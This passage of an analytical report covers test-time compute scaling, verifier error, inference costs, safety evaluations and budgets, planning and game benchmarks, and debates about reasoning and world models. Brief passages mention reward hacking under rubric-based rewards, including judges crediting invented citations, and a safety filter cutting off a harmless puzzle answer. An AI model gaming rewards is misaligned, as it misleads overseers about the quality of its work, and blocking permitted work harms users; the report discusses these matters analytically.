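Selecting the best answer with a verifier avoids this ceiling if the verifier is good enough. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens, and counted the ten as successful if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Any of ten shorter runs |
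|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The ten runs did best where a short attempt is enough to produce an answer. On the first three benchmarks, they overtook the single run only near the token limit, because an agent that has to read files and run programs needs a long attempt to make progress. On FrontierMath, ten runs did worse than one for three of the newest models. The large gains in the last two rows are the hardest to obtain in practice, since someone has to identify the right one among ten answers to an expert or medical question.

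Several agents can divide a task, pass on results and check one another, which independent samples cannot. Brown's main argument for them is that they save time. A model generates a chain of thought one token at a time, so if it needs a week of thinking, the user waits a week. Parallel methods such as voting are faster but use compute less efficiently. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can finish it at most ten times faster than one agent.

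It is less clear how much accuracy agents gain by cooperating. Ord asks how the power of a swarm grows with the number of agents, but AISI's equal-budget tests do not address this because their parallel runs never communicated.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a question are right. With a perfect verifier, drawing 50 samples yields a right answer 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% of the time. Now suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is therefore right only two-thirds of the time, whether the limit is 50 samples or 5,000.

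In general, if a share $p$ of the samples is right and the verifier accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The same verifier becomes much less useful as problems get harder.

| Share of samples that are right | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
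| 0.1% | 2% |

When only 1% of samples are right, the verifier can accept no more than about one in every 1,000 wrong answers if 90% of the answers it accepts are to be right. Repeated sampling is most attractive on these problems because a single attempt almost always fails.

A program can partly overcome the limit by collecting many accepted answers and taking the most common. This works well in the first example, where two thirds of the accepted answers are right. At a success rate of 1%, accepted wrong answers outnumber right ones by more than five to one, and voting helps only if the wrong answers differ from each other. A second verifier would also help if it made different mistakes from the first. If both had the same error rates and erred independently, 97% of the answers they both accepted in the first example would be right. A language model that checks the same answer twice is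 more likely to repeat its error than two independent verifiers are to make the same one.

This is why the straight lines for repeated sampling come mostly from mathematics and programming. According to the abstract that METR quotes, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that in fields without automatic verifiers, voting and reward models stopped improving beyond several hundred samples. A right answer was often among the samples, but these methods failed to select it. Lean is a nearly perfect verifier of formal proofs, but a program can pass its test suite and still fail on cases the tests don't cover.

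### Who pays

Ord estimates that the first reasoning models needed so little reinforcement learning that it added only about 1% to the cost of training. But reasoning chains that are 30 times longer make each answer cost 30 times as much, and the developer pays that for every user.

Reinforcement learning could in principle make long chains of reasoning less necessary. But if Ord reads OpenAI's charts correctly, using 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning improves performance only as much as using 100 times more at answer time. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that it had come to cost as much as pretraining by July 2025. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5.

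Ord estimates that matching the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. That step used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which Ord, citing Jones and Epoch AI, equates to a 1,000-fold increase in compute at answer time. Jones's own rate gives an increase of 15 × 15 = 225 times, which lowers the final figure to about 50,000. No developer can multiply its training bill by 50,000 either, so Ord's conclusion still holds, but his estimate is only a rough guide because changing one input changes it 20-fold.

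*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs. But it disputes that the costs will last. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. This is at the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate that costs fall 5 to 10 times a year. The causes include cheaper hardware, more concise reasoning and small models that imitate larger ones.

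Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running a popular set of benchmarks falls much faster, by a median of 73-fold a year. But the result depends heavily on the method. An average that gives more weight to the more precisely measured trends is about 32,000-fold a year, which drops to 27-fold after removing one trend distorted by o1, an unusually expensive model. Epoch AI also warns that small models that imitate others tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

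Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning limited. Ord took his slopes from a few points on unlabelled charts, and a better algorithm can change the slope. In one much smaller experiment, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO. This is a fair objection to the factor of 10,000, but it does not show that reinforcement learning now takes little enough compute to replace long chains.

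Both sides can be right about costs because they describe different buyers. *The Price of Progress*, a 2026 paper by Gundlach and colleagues that METR quotes, finds that any fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper while reaching the frontier takes more and more money. Costs will therefore fall for a company that is content with last year's performance, but may never fall for one that always wants the best model.

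A model can also cost more to run because it is doing a larger task. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether agents are becoming more expensive as they take on longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the agent's cost with what a human would charge for the same work. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research finds that the ratio of agent cost to human cost has not risen across successive frontier models. Even when it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months. On this evidence, better models account for more of the recent progress on long tasks than higher spending per hour of work does.

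### The faster rise since April 2024

Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a faster rise in the index's best scores to April 2024. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation. OpenAI did not release o1 until September, too late to explain a speedup in public models that spring, but the April date is estimated from scattered scores and could be some months off. The timing alone therefore does not rule out reasoning models as the main cause.

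The size of the effect supports the explanation better. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning had the same effect on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks as a tenfold increase in training compute. This is a large jump, though it applies to subjects in which reasoning helps most. A single jump also raises the index once without permanently increasing its rate of growth. To keep the index rising faster, developers had to keep increasing reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning chains, which they did. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025.

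Epoch AI notes that models' ability to reason without writing intermediate text also appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to be the reason. Reasoning models can therefore plausibly explain much of the faster progress in mathematics, science and programming from late 2024, but probably not how it began or all of its continuation. Measuring how much they explain would require the same index for models with their reasoning switched off.

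### Safety tests at one budget

A single score is incomplete if it depends on the compute budget. In his 2026 ICML talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that developers report performance as a curve over compute and revise their safety frameworks accordingly. In The Transcript Desk's interview *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he said that one score per benchmark was reasonable for GPT-2 but stopped making sense once prompting a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers. He praised the ARC benchmarks for plotting scores against cost. Brown's employer sells test-time compute, but AISI's independent measurements support the same recommendation.

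Evaluators can still summarise a curve with a single, carefully chosen number. The options METR discusses include the cost of reaching a fixed score and the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. For most tasks today, METR expects agents to do better than humans on small budgets and worse on large ones.

The choice of token budget matters most when a score triggers safety measures. Developers' frameworks typically require stronger protections once a model crosses a capability threshold. If a framework set the threshold at an eight-hour horizon in computer security, the best models in AISI's tests would have been well below it with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million. A small budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

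Brown says that safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million, or 100,000 times as much. He wants evaluators to project what a model could do at such budgets, which is risky with present data. In AISI's tests, 20 times more tokens made the horizon seven times longer. At that rate, 100,000 times more tokens would extend a two-hour horizon to about 3,500 hours. But the curves usually flatten somewhere, and evaluators can't tell where from a cheap test. AISI lists how to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones as an open question.

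Thresholds on training compute have a related weakness, because a model below the threshold can improve by using more compute at answer time. At Jones's rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 3,400 times more answer-time compute to match one trained with 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla argues that performance levels off before extra answer-time compute could close such a large gap, so training thresholds remain useful, though regulators should allow for some improvement after training.

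The cost of using a capability also falls after a model is tested. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so expensive runs would give society a year to prepare. At Epoch AI's rate of 5- to 10-fold a year, the same fall would take four to six years. That leaves more time to prepare, but it also means a model can become dangerous long after its release, when people with less money can afford to use the capability. Spending more can't speed up every test, either. Brown says that if models can work for months, the only sure way to find out what one does after a month is to run it for a month.

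## How well do these systems plan where answers are hard to check?

Most of the gains described so far come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. Developers hope that better reasoning also helps with other kinds of planning. The clearest measurements of this come from puzzles and games, which differ from competition mathematics but still have definite results. There is much less evidence for work that nobody can mark exactly, such as a research report.

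### Blocksworld in disguise

In Blocksworld, a hand has to rearrange blocks on a table into a given set of stacks. It holds one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. *PlanBench* (2022) turned this and similar planning tasks into a benchmark. GPT-4, the better of the two models in its first experiments, did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests.

Blocksworld is an old textbook problem, so a model may remember solutions instead of planning. The benchmark therefore includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but different names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reprints a prompt in which picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". Attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", which stand for a clear top, a place on the table and an empty hand. Both versions are equally hard for a conventional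 planning program, which ignores the names, but the names do affect language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter, for example, cut off one answer as possibly dangerous.

OpenAI's o1-preview planned much better than earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of 600 plain problems with three to five blocks. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems, where earlier models had solved at most a few percent, and 37.3% when the names were random, where earlier models had solved none. The model could evidently plan without familiar words, but much less reliably. Its success rate also fell quickly on 110 harder problems, even with the ordinary names.

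The latest scores come from much larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the rules in a formal planning language, PDDL, and could not use tools. A program checked every plan. The updated study includes models from 2026.

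| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Each system attempted 360 tasks of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is impressive because Scorpion Maidu won a section of the most recent International Planning Competition. Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were random.

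In its reasoning traces, it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the structure of the rules. Recognition does not explain why it did so well, even if it helped with recalling a known method. It lost only 7 of 141 solved tasks in the four domains it never recognised, and a net 7 of 104 in the others.

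The totals hide large differences between domains. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 29. The Gemini models often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This always works and needs almost no search, though the plan may be longer than necessary. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, the conventional planner solved more tasks, 22 to 15. It also solved more in Rovers, a domain about managing resources, 31 to 16.

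Corrêa and colleagues accepted valid plans of any length. They note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one. Those planners also ran on a single processor core, often for only seconds, while the language models needed clusters of graphics chips.

### Letting a verifier decide

In response to the early failures, Subbarao Kambhampati proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and an external verifier decides whether to accept them. For example, if the fourth step is to pick up a block that has another on top of it, the verifier reports the error, a program adds the report to the prompt, and the model tries again.

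If the verifier is exact, every plan it accepts is correct, even if the model is unreliable. But the model may never suggest a correct plan. Someone also has to supply the verifier's rules, which is easy for Blocksworld but hard for a company reorganisation.

LLM-Modulo differs from sampling several independent answers in its use of an error report. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) compared the two methods on chess puzzles, with ten responses per puzzle for each. General language models did better with "modulo-style" prompting, while models trained specifically on chess gained more from ten independent attempts. One plausible reason is that chess-trained models have had little practice using written corrections.

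Adding a formal planning system can also help a great deal, depending on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested several models on four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, with and without a group of agents built around PDDL. The agents raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the agents, when it solved every problem in three tasks and more than 90% in the fourth. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without them, although a verifier would still identify the roughly 3% of its plans to reject.

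### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down once a puzzle becomes large enough. They used puzzles whose size can be increased step by step, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, with a third peg to use along the way. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ discs has $2^N - 1$ moves, so 7 discs take 127 moves and 8 take 255.

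The models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Anthropic's Claude solved fewer than 80% of the 7-disc puzzles and almost none of the 8-disc ones. He considers this devastating because first-year students routinely write programs that solve the puzzle.

Occasional mistakes would not produce such a sudden drop. If a model solves 7 discs 75% of the time and has the same chance of a mistake at every move, it should solve 8 discs about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time, because 8 discs take about twice as many moves. The models also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that even giving the models the solution algorithm did not help.

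Critics replied that the test measured how long a list the models could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas a much shorter Blocksworld plan can involve many more choices.

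That distinction is useful, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. The program is a standard textbook example that a model can reproduce from memory, and the comment describes its tests as preliminary. Apple's researchers replied that the failures occurred well within the models' text limits. With 8 discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, too early for lack of space to explain it convincingly.

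A stronger objection is that some of Apple's starting positions had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. A model's failure to solve them is not evidence that it reasons badly. The Tower of Hanoi can always be solved, so this objection concerns River Crossing, in which a small boat has to carry a group across a river without leaving certain passengers together.

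Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with 8 discs, but argues that an artificial general intelligence should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That may be a sensible standard for a product, but a person who loses track at move 40 may still know how to plan.

Newer reasoning models can write much longer plans. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the collapse was a quirk of older models. Corrêa and colleagues did not test the Tower of Hanoi, but their Blocksworld results give his claim some independent support. The models produced several valid Blocksworld plans of more than 200 steps. In an elevator-control task, GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the 1,023-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs. The models still failed on many of the largest problems.

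### Chess in 2026

Planning is harder against an opponent, because the plan has to work against the opponent's replies. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated language models' ratings on the chess website Lichess's blitz scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071, while the median grandmaster has 2,730. Gemini would therefore score about 5% of the points against that grandmaster. Its rating is respectable for a general model but far below those of specialised chess programs.

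Bhaskar and colleagues also trained QUEEN, a model with 4 billion parameters that reached 2,697 and explains its moves in English. They connected a small language model to a version of Leela Chess Zero's network, which already plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. They then trained QUEEN in a loop similar to AlphaGo Zero's. In each round, QUEEN suggested three promising moves, analysed the position after each, and combined the analyses into a better explanation of the original position. The researchers then trained it to produce that explanation directly.

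Seven rounds raised QUEEN's rating from 1,782 to 2,697. Leela's network was available from the start, so it can't explain the improvement alone, though QUEEN could hardly have become so strong without it. The result suggests that general models are weaker at chess mainly because of how developers train them, not because they write answers token by token.

General models also make illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) sorted positions by how closely they resemble those a model is likely to have seen. Illegal moves became more common as positions became less familiar, and in the least familiar group every GPT model tested made them at least 70% of the time. A player who loses track of the pieces can't plan, but this weakness is avoidable, since the board-game network that Schultz and colleagues trained tracked even randomly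 generated boards almost without error.

Complete chess games show a similar pattern. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play each other on a platform run by Kaggle. A model received the position and the previous moves but no list of legal ones, and it lost after four illegal attempts in a row. The models were roughly level in the opening, where they almost always chose the popular Sicilian Defence. Differences between them appeared in the middle of the game, and the weaker models made more illegal moves as the game went on.

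Different tests can give very different ratings. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested over 50 models, and only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. OpenAI's o3 had a rating of only 758 at low reasoning effort. These were older models, and they had to request information and submit moves through a conversation, so the test also measured how well they followed the procedure.

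Single positions avoid some of these complications. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions with one best move each. In December 2025 no leading model got 40% right, whereas the two best of five human players got 75% on samples of 20. An audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude had often used up their tokens without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. Epoch AI then required models to answer when their token budget ran out. Scores remained broadly similar, so this flaw did not explain the generally weak results.

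Skill at one game does not guarantee skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro was the best chess player in Game Arena but lost an average of 15 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands at poker. GPT-5.2 won 47 per 100 hands but was well behind Gemini at chess. Gemini also came first in Werewolf, a game in which players talk, lie and vote on who among them is secretly a werewolf. Werewolf still has a clear winner, but players have to predict what others will believe, which the rules don't specify.

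### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player starts without being told the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a system has to explore, build a model that predicts what its actions will do, and decide which outcomes are worth pursuing before it can plan how to reach one.

Language models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games at first. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold (or "harness") and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

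With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
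| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns use the same model, so the gap shows how much the score depends on memory between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games solved in both harnesses, the model also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it did not have to work out the same things again.

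Memory may also explain why low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness. A model that reasons in hidden text and then loses that text could do worse than one that puts everything in its notes. ARC Prize does not test this explanation.

TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness alone. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves the model's own work but does not supply a search procedure or a verifier. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points from changing only the model. Changing the harness added another 36 points with Astra at maximum effort. ARC Prize would have to test Sol with a comparable adapter to tell whether an older model could also have made good use of preserved reasoning. For now, the Standard harness scores are the fair comparison between the two models, while Astra's 99.9%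 shows what it can do when its developer manages its memory.

Astra's notes are good evidence that it plans. It recorded objects, coordinates and the effects of actions in its own compact notation, then listed the moves it intended to make. In separate tests with a third harness, PRO-LONG, it could also run code. For one maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. It built its own world model and search, although developers supplied the tools for running them.

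Astra also needed little trial and error. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. But its human participants were members of the public without special puzzle experience, and they had no scratch pad.

OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but this is true only with the adapter. ARC Prize does not consider Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed goals in which the same action always has the same effect. A player can therefore test a guess about the rules and trust the result.

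### Rewards without an exact check

A research report gives no such feedback. To train a model to write one, developers can have another model judge whether its reports meet written criteria, often called a rubric. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for answering the question, 3 for citing original sources, 2 for discussing conflicting evidence and 2 for being concise. A report that does everything except discuss conflicting evidence earns 8 out of 10, or a reward of 0.8.

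The reinforcement learning algorithm can use this number as it would a right-or-wrong result. If four reports score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, their advantages under GRPO are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Partial credit is useful on hard tasks because the model can learn from a group of answers even if none is fully satisfactory.

A high score may not mean a good report. A judge that doesn't open the sources may give full marks for invented citations, and a report can meet every criterion and still reach the wrong conclusion. Training on such scores can therefore lead to reward hacking, as DeepSeek found with its rewards for helpfulness. A verifier's errors also limit how much a system gains from sampling more answers.

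HealthBench is a task of this kind, since it scores medical advice against criteria written by doctors. Extra tokens barely helped on it in tests by McFadyen and colleagues. But those tests measured the effect of extra computation at answer time, so they do not show how much training on such criteria would help, or whether the benefit would transfer to other subjects.

Noam Brown thinks the doubts about tasks without exact checks are exaggerated. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he points to Deep Research, OpenAI's agent that searches the web and writes reports. He argues that it is popular and works extremely well, even though nobody can easily verify whether a report is good. He calls it an "existence proof" that reasoning models can succeed without easily verifiable rewards.

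Deep Research's popularity is a reasonable answer to the claim that reasoning models are useful only for mathematics and code. But popularity is weak evidence of quality, because people who ask for a research report often don't know enough to find its mistakes. Many parts of the work can also be checked, such as finding the right document or copying a date correctly. Deep Research could have improved through training on those parts, so its success does not show that a model can learn good judgement from a reward that only approximates it.

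Brown doesn't expect every method from Go to transfer. Self-play works in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because it leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat. He says that the same kind of self-play would produce "really weird behavior" in mathematics, where proof checkers can at least verify proofs.

None of these results measures how much reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves open-ended planning. Researchers could take one base model, train one copy on mathematics and code, train another with rubrics, and give both copies the same tools. Experts who did not know which model wrote each answer could then compare the copies' answers with the base model's on unfamiliar tasks. This test would separate the effect of the rewards from that of better pretraining or web access.

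Even expert judges may not be able to tell whether a plan would work. A business strategy can look sensible and fail a year later for reasons nobody foresaw. Brown gives the example of a drug meant to extend human life, where it would take a long time to learn whether it works and whether it has terrible side effects.

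## Is the change incremental or fundamental?

Researchers who agree on every benchmark score can still disagree about whether the paradigm has changed. Some think the decisive step is still to come and will require a separate search procedure, a model of the physical world, or learning from experience instead of text. Others think it came with the first reasoning models in 2024, and still others think those models only extend what came before. They often misunderstand each other because they apply different tests from among the four.

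### A separate search

Thore Graepel helped to build AlphaGo. He left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 to found a London company, Metis Reasoning, and that autumn he argued in MIT Technology Review that language models do not reason. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin summarised his essay and the replies to it in *AlphaGo核心作者* (2026). Graepel borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. His argument runs roughly as follows:

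1. A system reasons only if it keeps an explicit record of what it believes, how confident it is and on what evidence, and revises that record as it learns more.
2. AlphaGo kept such a record in its search tree. This is how it found move 37, which its policy network had rated as very unlikely for a human.
3. A language model has no such record. Its parameters mix what it knows with how it uses that knowledge, and its chain of thought is more next-token prediction.
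4. A chain of thought therefore prolongs intuition without turning it into deliberation, and a larger model will only have better intuition.

He adds that models often make up their explanations afterwards. In medicine, this makes it hard to find out whether a wrong diagnosis came from a faulty inference, bad evidence or a false assumption.

*Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) proposes a way to build the missing record. A separate judge would accept a new claim only when the evidence supports it, and the system would choose each step by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. For example, if four diagnoses are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A test that narrows them down to two removes 1 bit, while a test that only confirms or excludes one of the four removes 0.81 bits on average, so the system would order the first test.

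AlphaGo is an awkward precedent for this design because, by Graepel's own standard, it did not fully separate knowledge from reasoning either. Its search tree shows which moves it examined and how it rated them, but a value network produced the ratings, and the reasons for them are hidden in that network's parameters.

A chain of thought does more than prolong intuition. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that written steps increase what a transformer can compute. Antikythera's *Generality* describes experiments in which language models did psychological tasks designed to expose human biases. Without a chain of thought, the models tended to take the same mental shortcuts as people, but writing out the steps makes them work more like System 2. Graepel could accept all this and still object that nothing outside the model judges the steps.

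David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, replied that humans fail the same criteria. He said that nobody can inspect a person's beliefs directly, and that people don't store knowledge separately from their reasoning and make up explanations afterwards. Graepel answered that people do reason poorly on their own, better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud said that language models with similar tools should then count as reasoning too, and asked whether Graepel planned to build such a system.

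Jiqizhixin reports that Graepel wants language models to propose approaches, operate tools and help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. He therefore agrees with Duvenaud that a language model can be part of a reasoning system. The remaining dispute is whether the record, and the judge that decides what goes into it, have to be separate from the model. GPT-6 Astra already keeps notes when it plays unfamiliar games, and in some tests it wrote programs to compare its predictions with what happened. But no independent judge decides what goes into those notes, and the model can ignore the notes.

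Mathematics already has such a judge in Lean. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is right, nobody has to trust Claude's chain of thought to accept the result. This answers Graepel well where proof checkers exist, but no program can check a diagnosis in the same way.

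Graepel has a commercial interest in the argument and has offered little public evidence for it so far. *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026) reports that scientists connected to the founders' biotechnology ventures have tested a Metis prototype. Graepel expects to offer a version for outside testing within three to six months, but the company hasn't published independent benchmarks. Ioannis Antonoglou, who also worked on AlphaGo, has a different view. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, he names planning as one of the keys to further progress, but he looks for it in combinations of reinforcement learning and language models.

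### A world model

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, praised Graepel's essay. He added that real reasoning must involve search and that language models can't search. The second claim is wrong by the definition of search used here, since R1-Zero tried out alternatives and abandoned some of them. LeCun's proposal that machines search over predicted states of the world instead of pieces of text is more interesting than this objection.

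He argues that an agent can plan only if it can predict what its actions will do, and that text contains too little about the physical world to learn this from. Predicting video in full detail is wasteful, because nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move. He concludes that machines should learn from video and other sensory data, predict only an abstract summary of what comes next, and use those predictions to plan.

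LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An encoder turns what the machine sees into a vector $s$. A predictor takes this vector and a possible action $a$ and outputs the vector for the situation that should follow. A cost function $C$ measures how bad a predicted situation is, for example how far it is from the goal $g$. To plan $H$ actions ahead, the machine looks for the sequence with the lowest cost:

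$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} C(\hat{s}_{H+1}, g) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{s}_1 = s \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

The machine then carries out the first action, takes a new observation and makes a new plan. Unlike AlphaGo, which was given the rules of Go, LeCun's machine has to learn its predictor, so an error in one predicted step carries over into the next.

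Meta tested the idea on robot arms with V-JEPA 2, a model that Assran, Bardes and colleagues described in 2025. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the vectors for the hidden parts. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, without rewards. To choose a movement, the program sampled many candidates, predicted their results, kept the candidates whose results came closest to a picture of the goal, and sampled new ones similar to those.

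The robots worked in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a model that generated the predicted video. This difference supports LeCun's case for predicting summaries.

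However, the researchers gave the robot two intermediate pictures for each of these tasks, one with the object in its grip and one with it near its destination. In the speed comparison, the program looked only one action ahead. The researchers therefore did the longer part of the planning, so the experiment is better evidence for learned prediction than for long-range planning.

V-JEPA 2 departs further from the next-token paradigm than reasoning models do. It uses a different architecture, and its program explicitly searches before each movement. But its training signal resembles a language model's, because both learn by predicting missing parts of existing data.

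The best reply to LeCun is that language models can acquire or build world models too. Schultz and colleagues' board-game network acquired one, and Astra built one in its maze game. These examples refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't predict consequences, but both come from small, rule-bound worlds. It is still an open question whether text, images and tool use are enough to predict consequences in a kitchen or on a building site.

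LeCun's prediction is also narrower than his remark about search. Transformer reports that, before he left Meta in 2025, he said nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". He has since founded AMI Labs to develop world models. A language model combined with a learned physical simulator could reach human-level AI without contradicting his prediction.

### Experience in place of human text

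David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, object to relying on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers will soon have used most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An agent that acts and observes the results can keep producing new data, which becomes more useful as the agent improves. They therefore expect experience to become the main source of progress, as it was for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

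"Welcome to the Era of Experience" illustrates the limits of imitation with a thought experiment. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and more writing from the same period wouldn't have corrected it. To find the mistake, the model would have had to make predictions and test them against the world.

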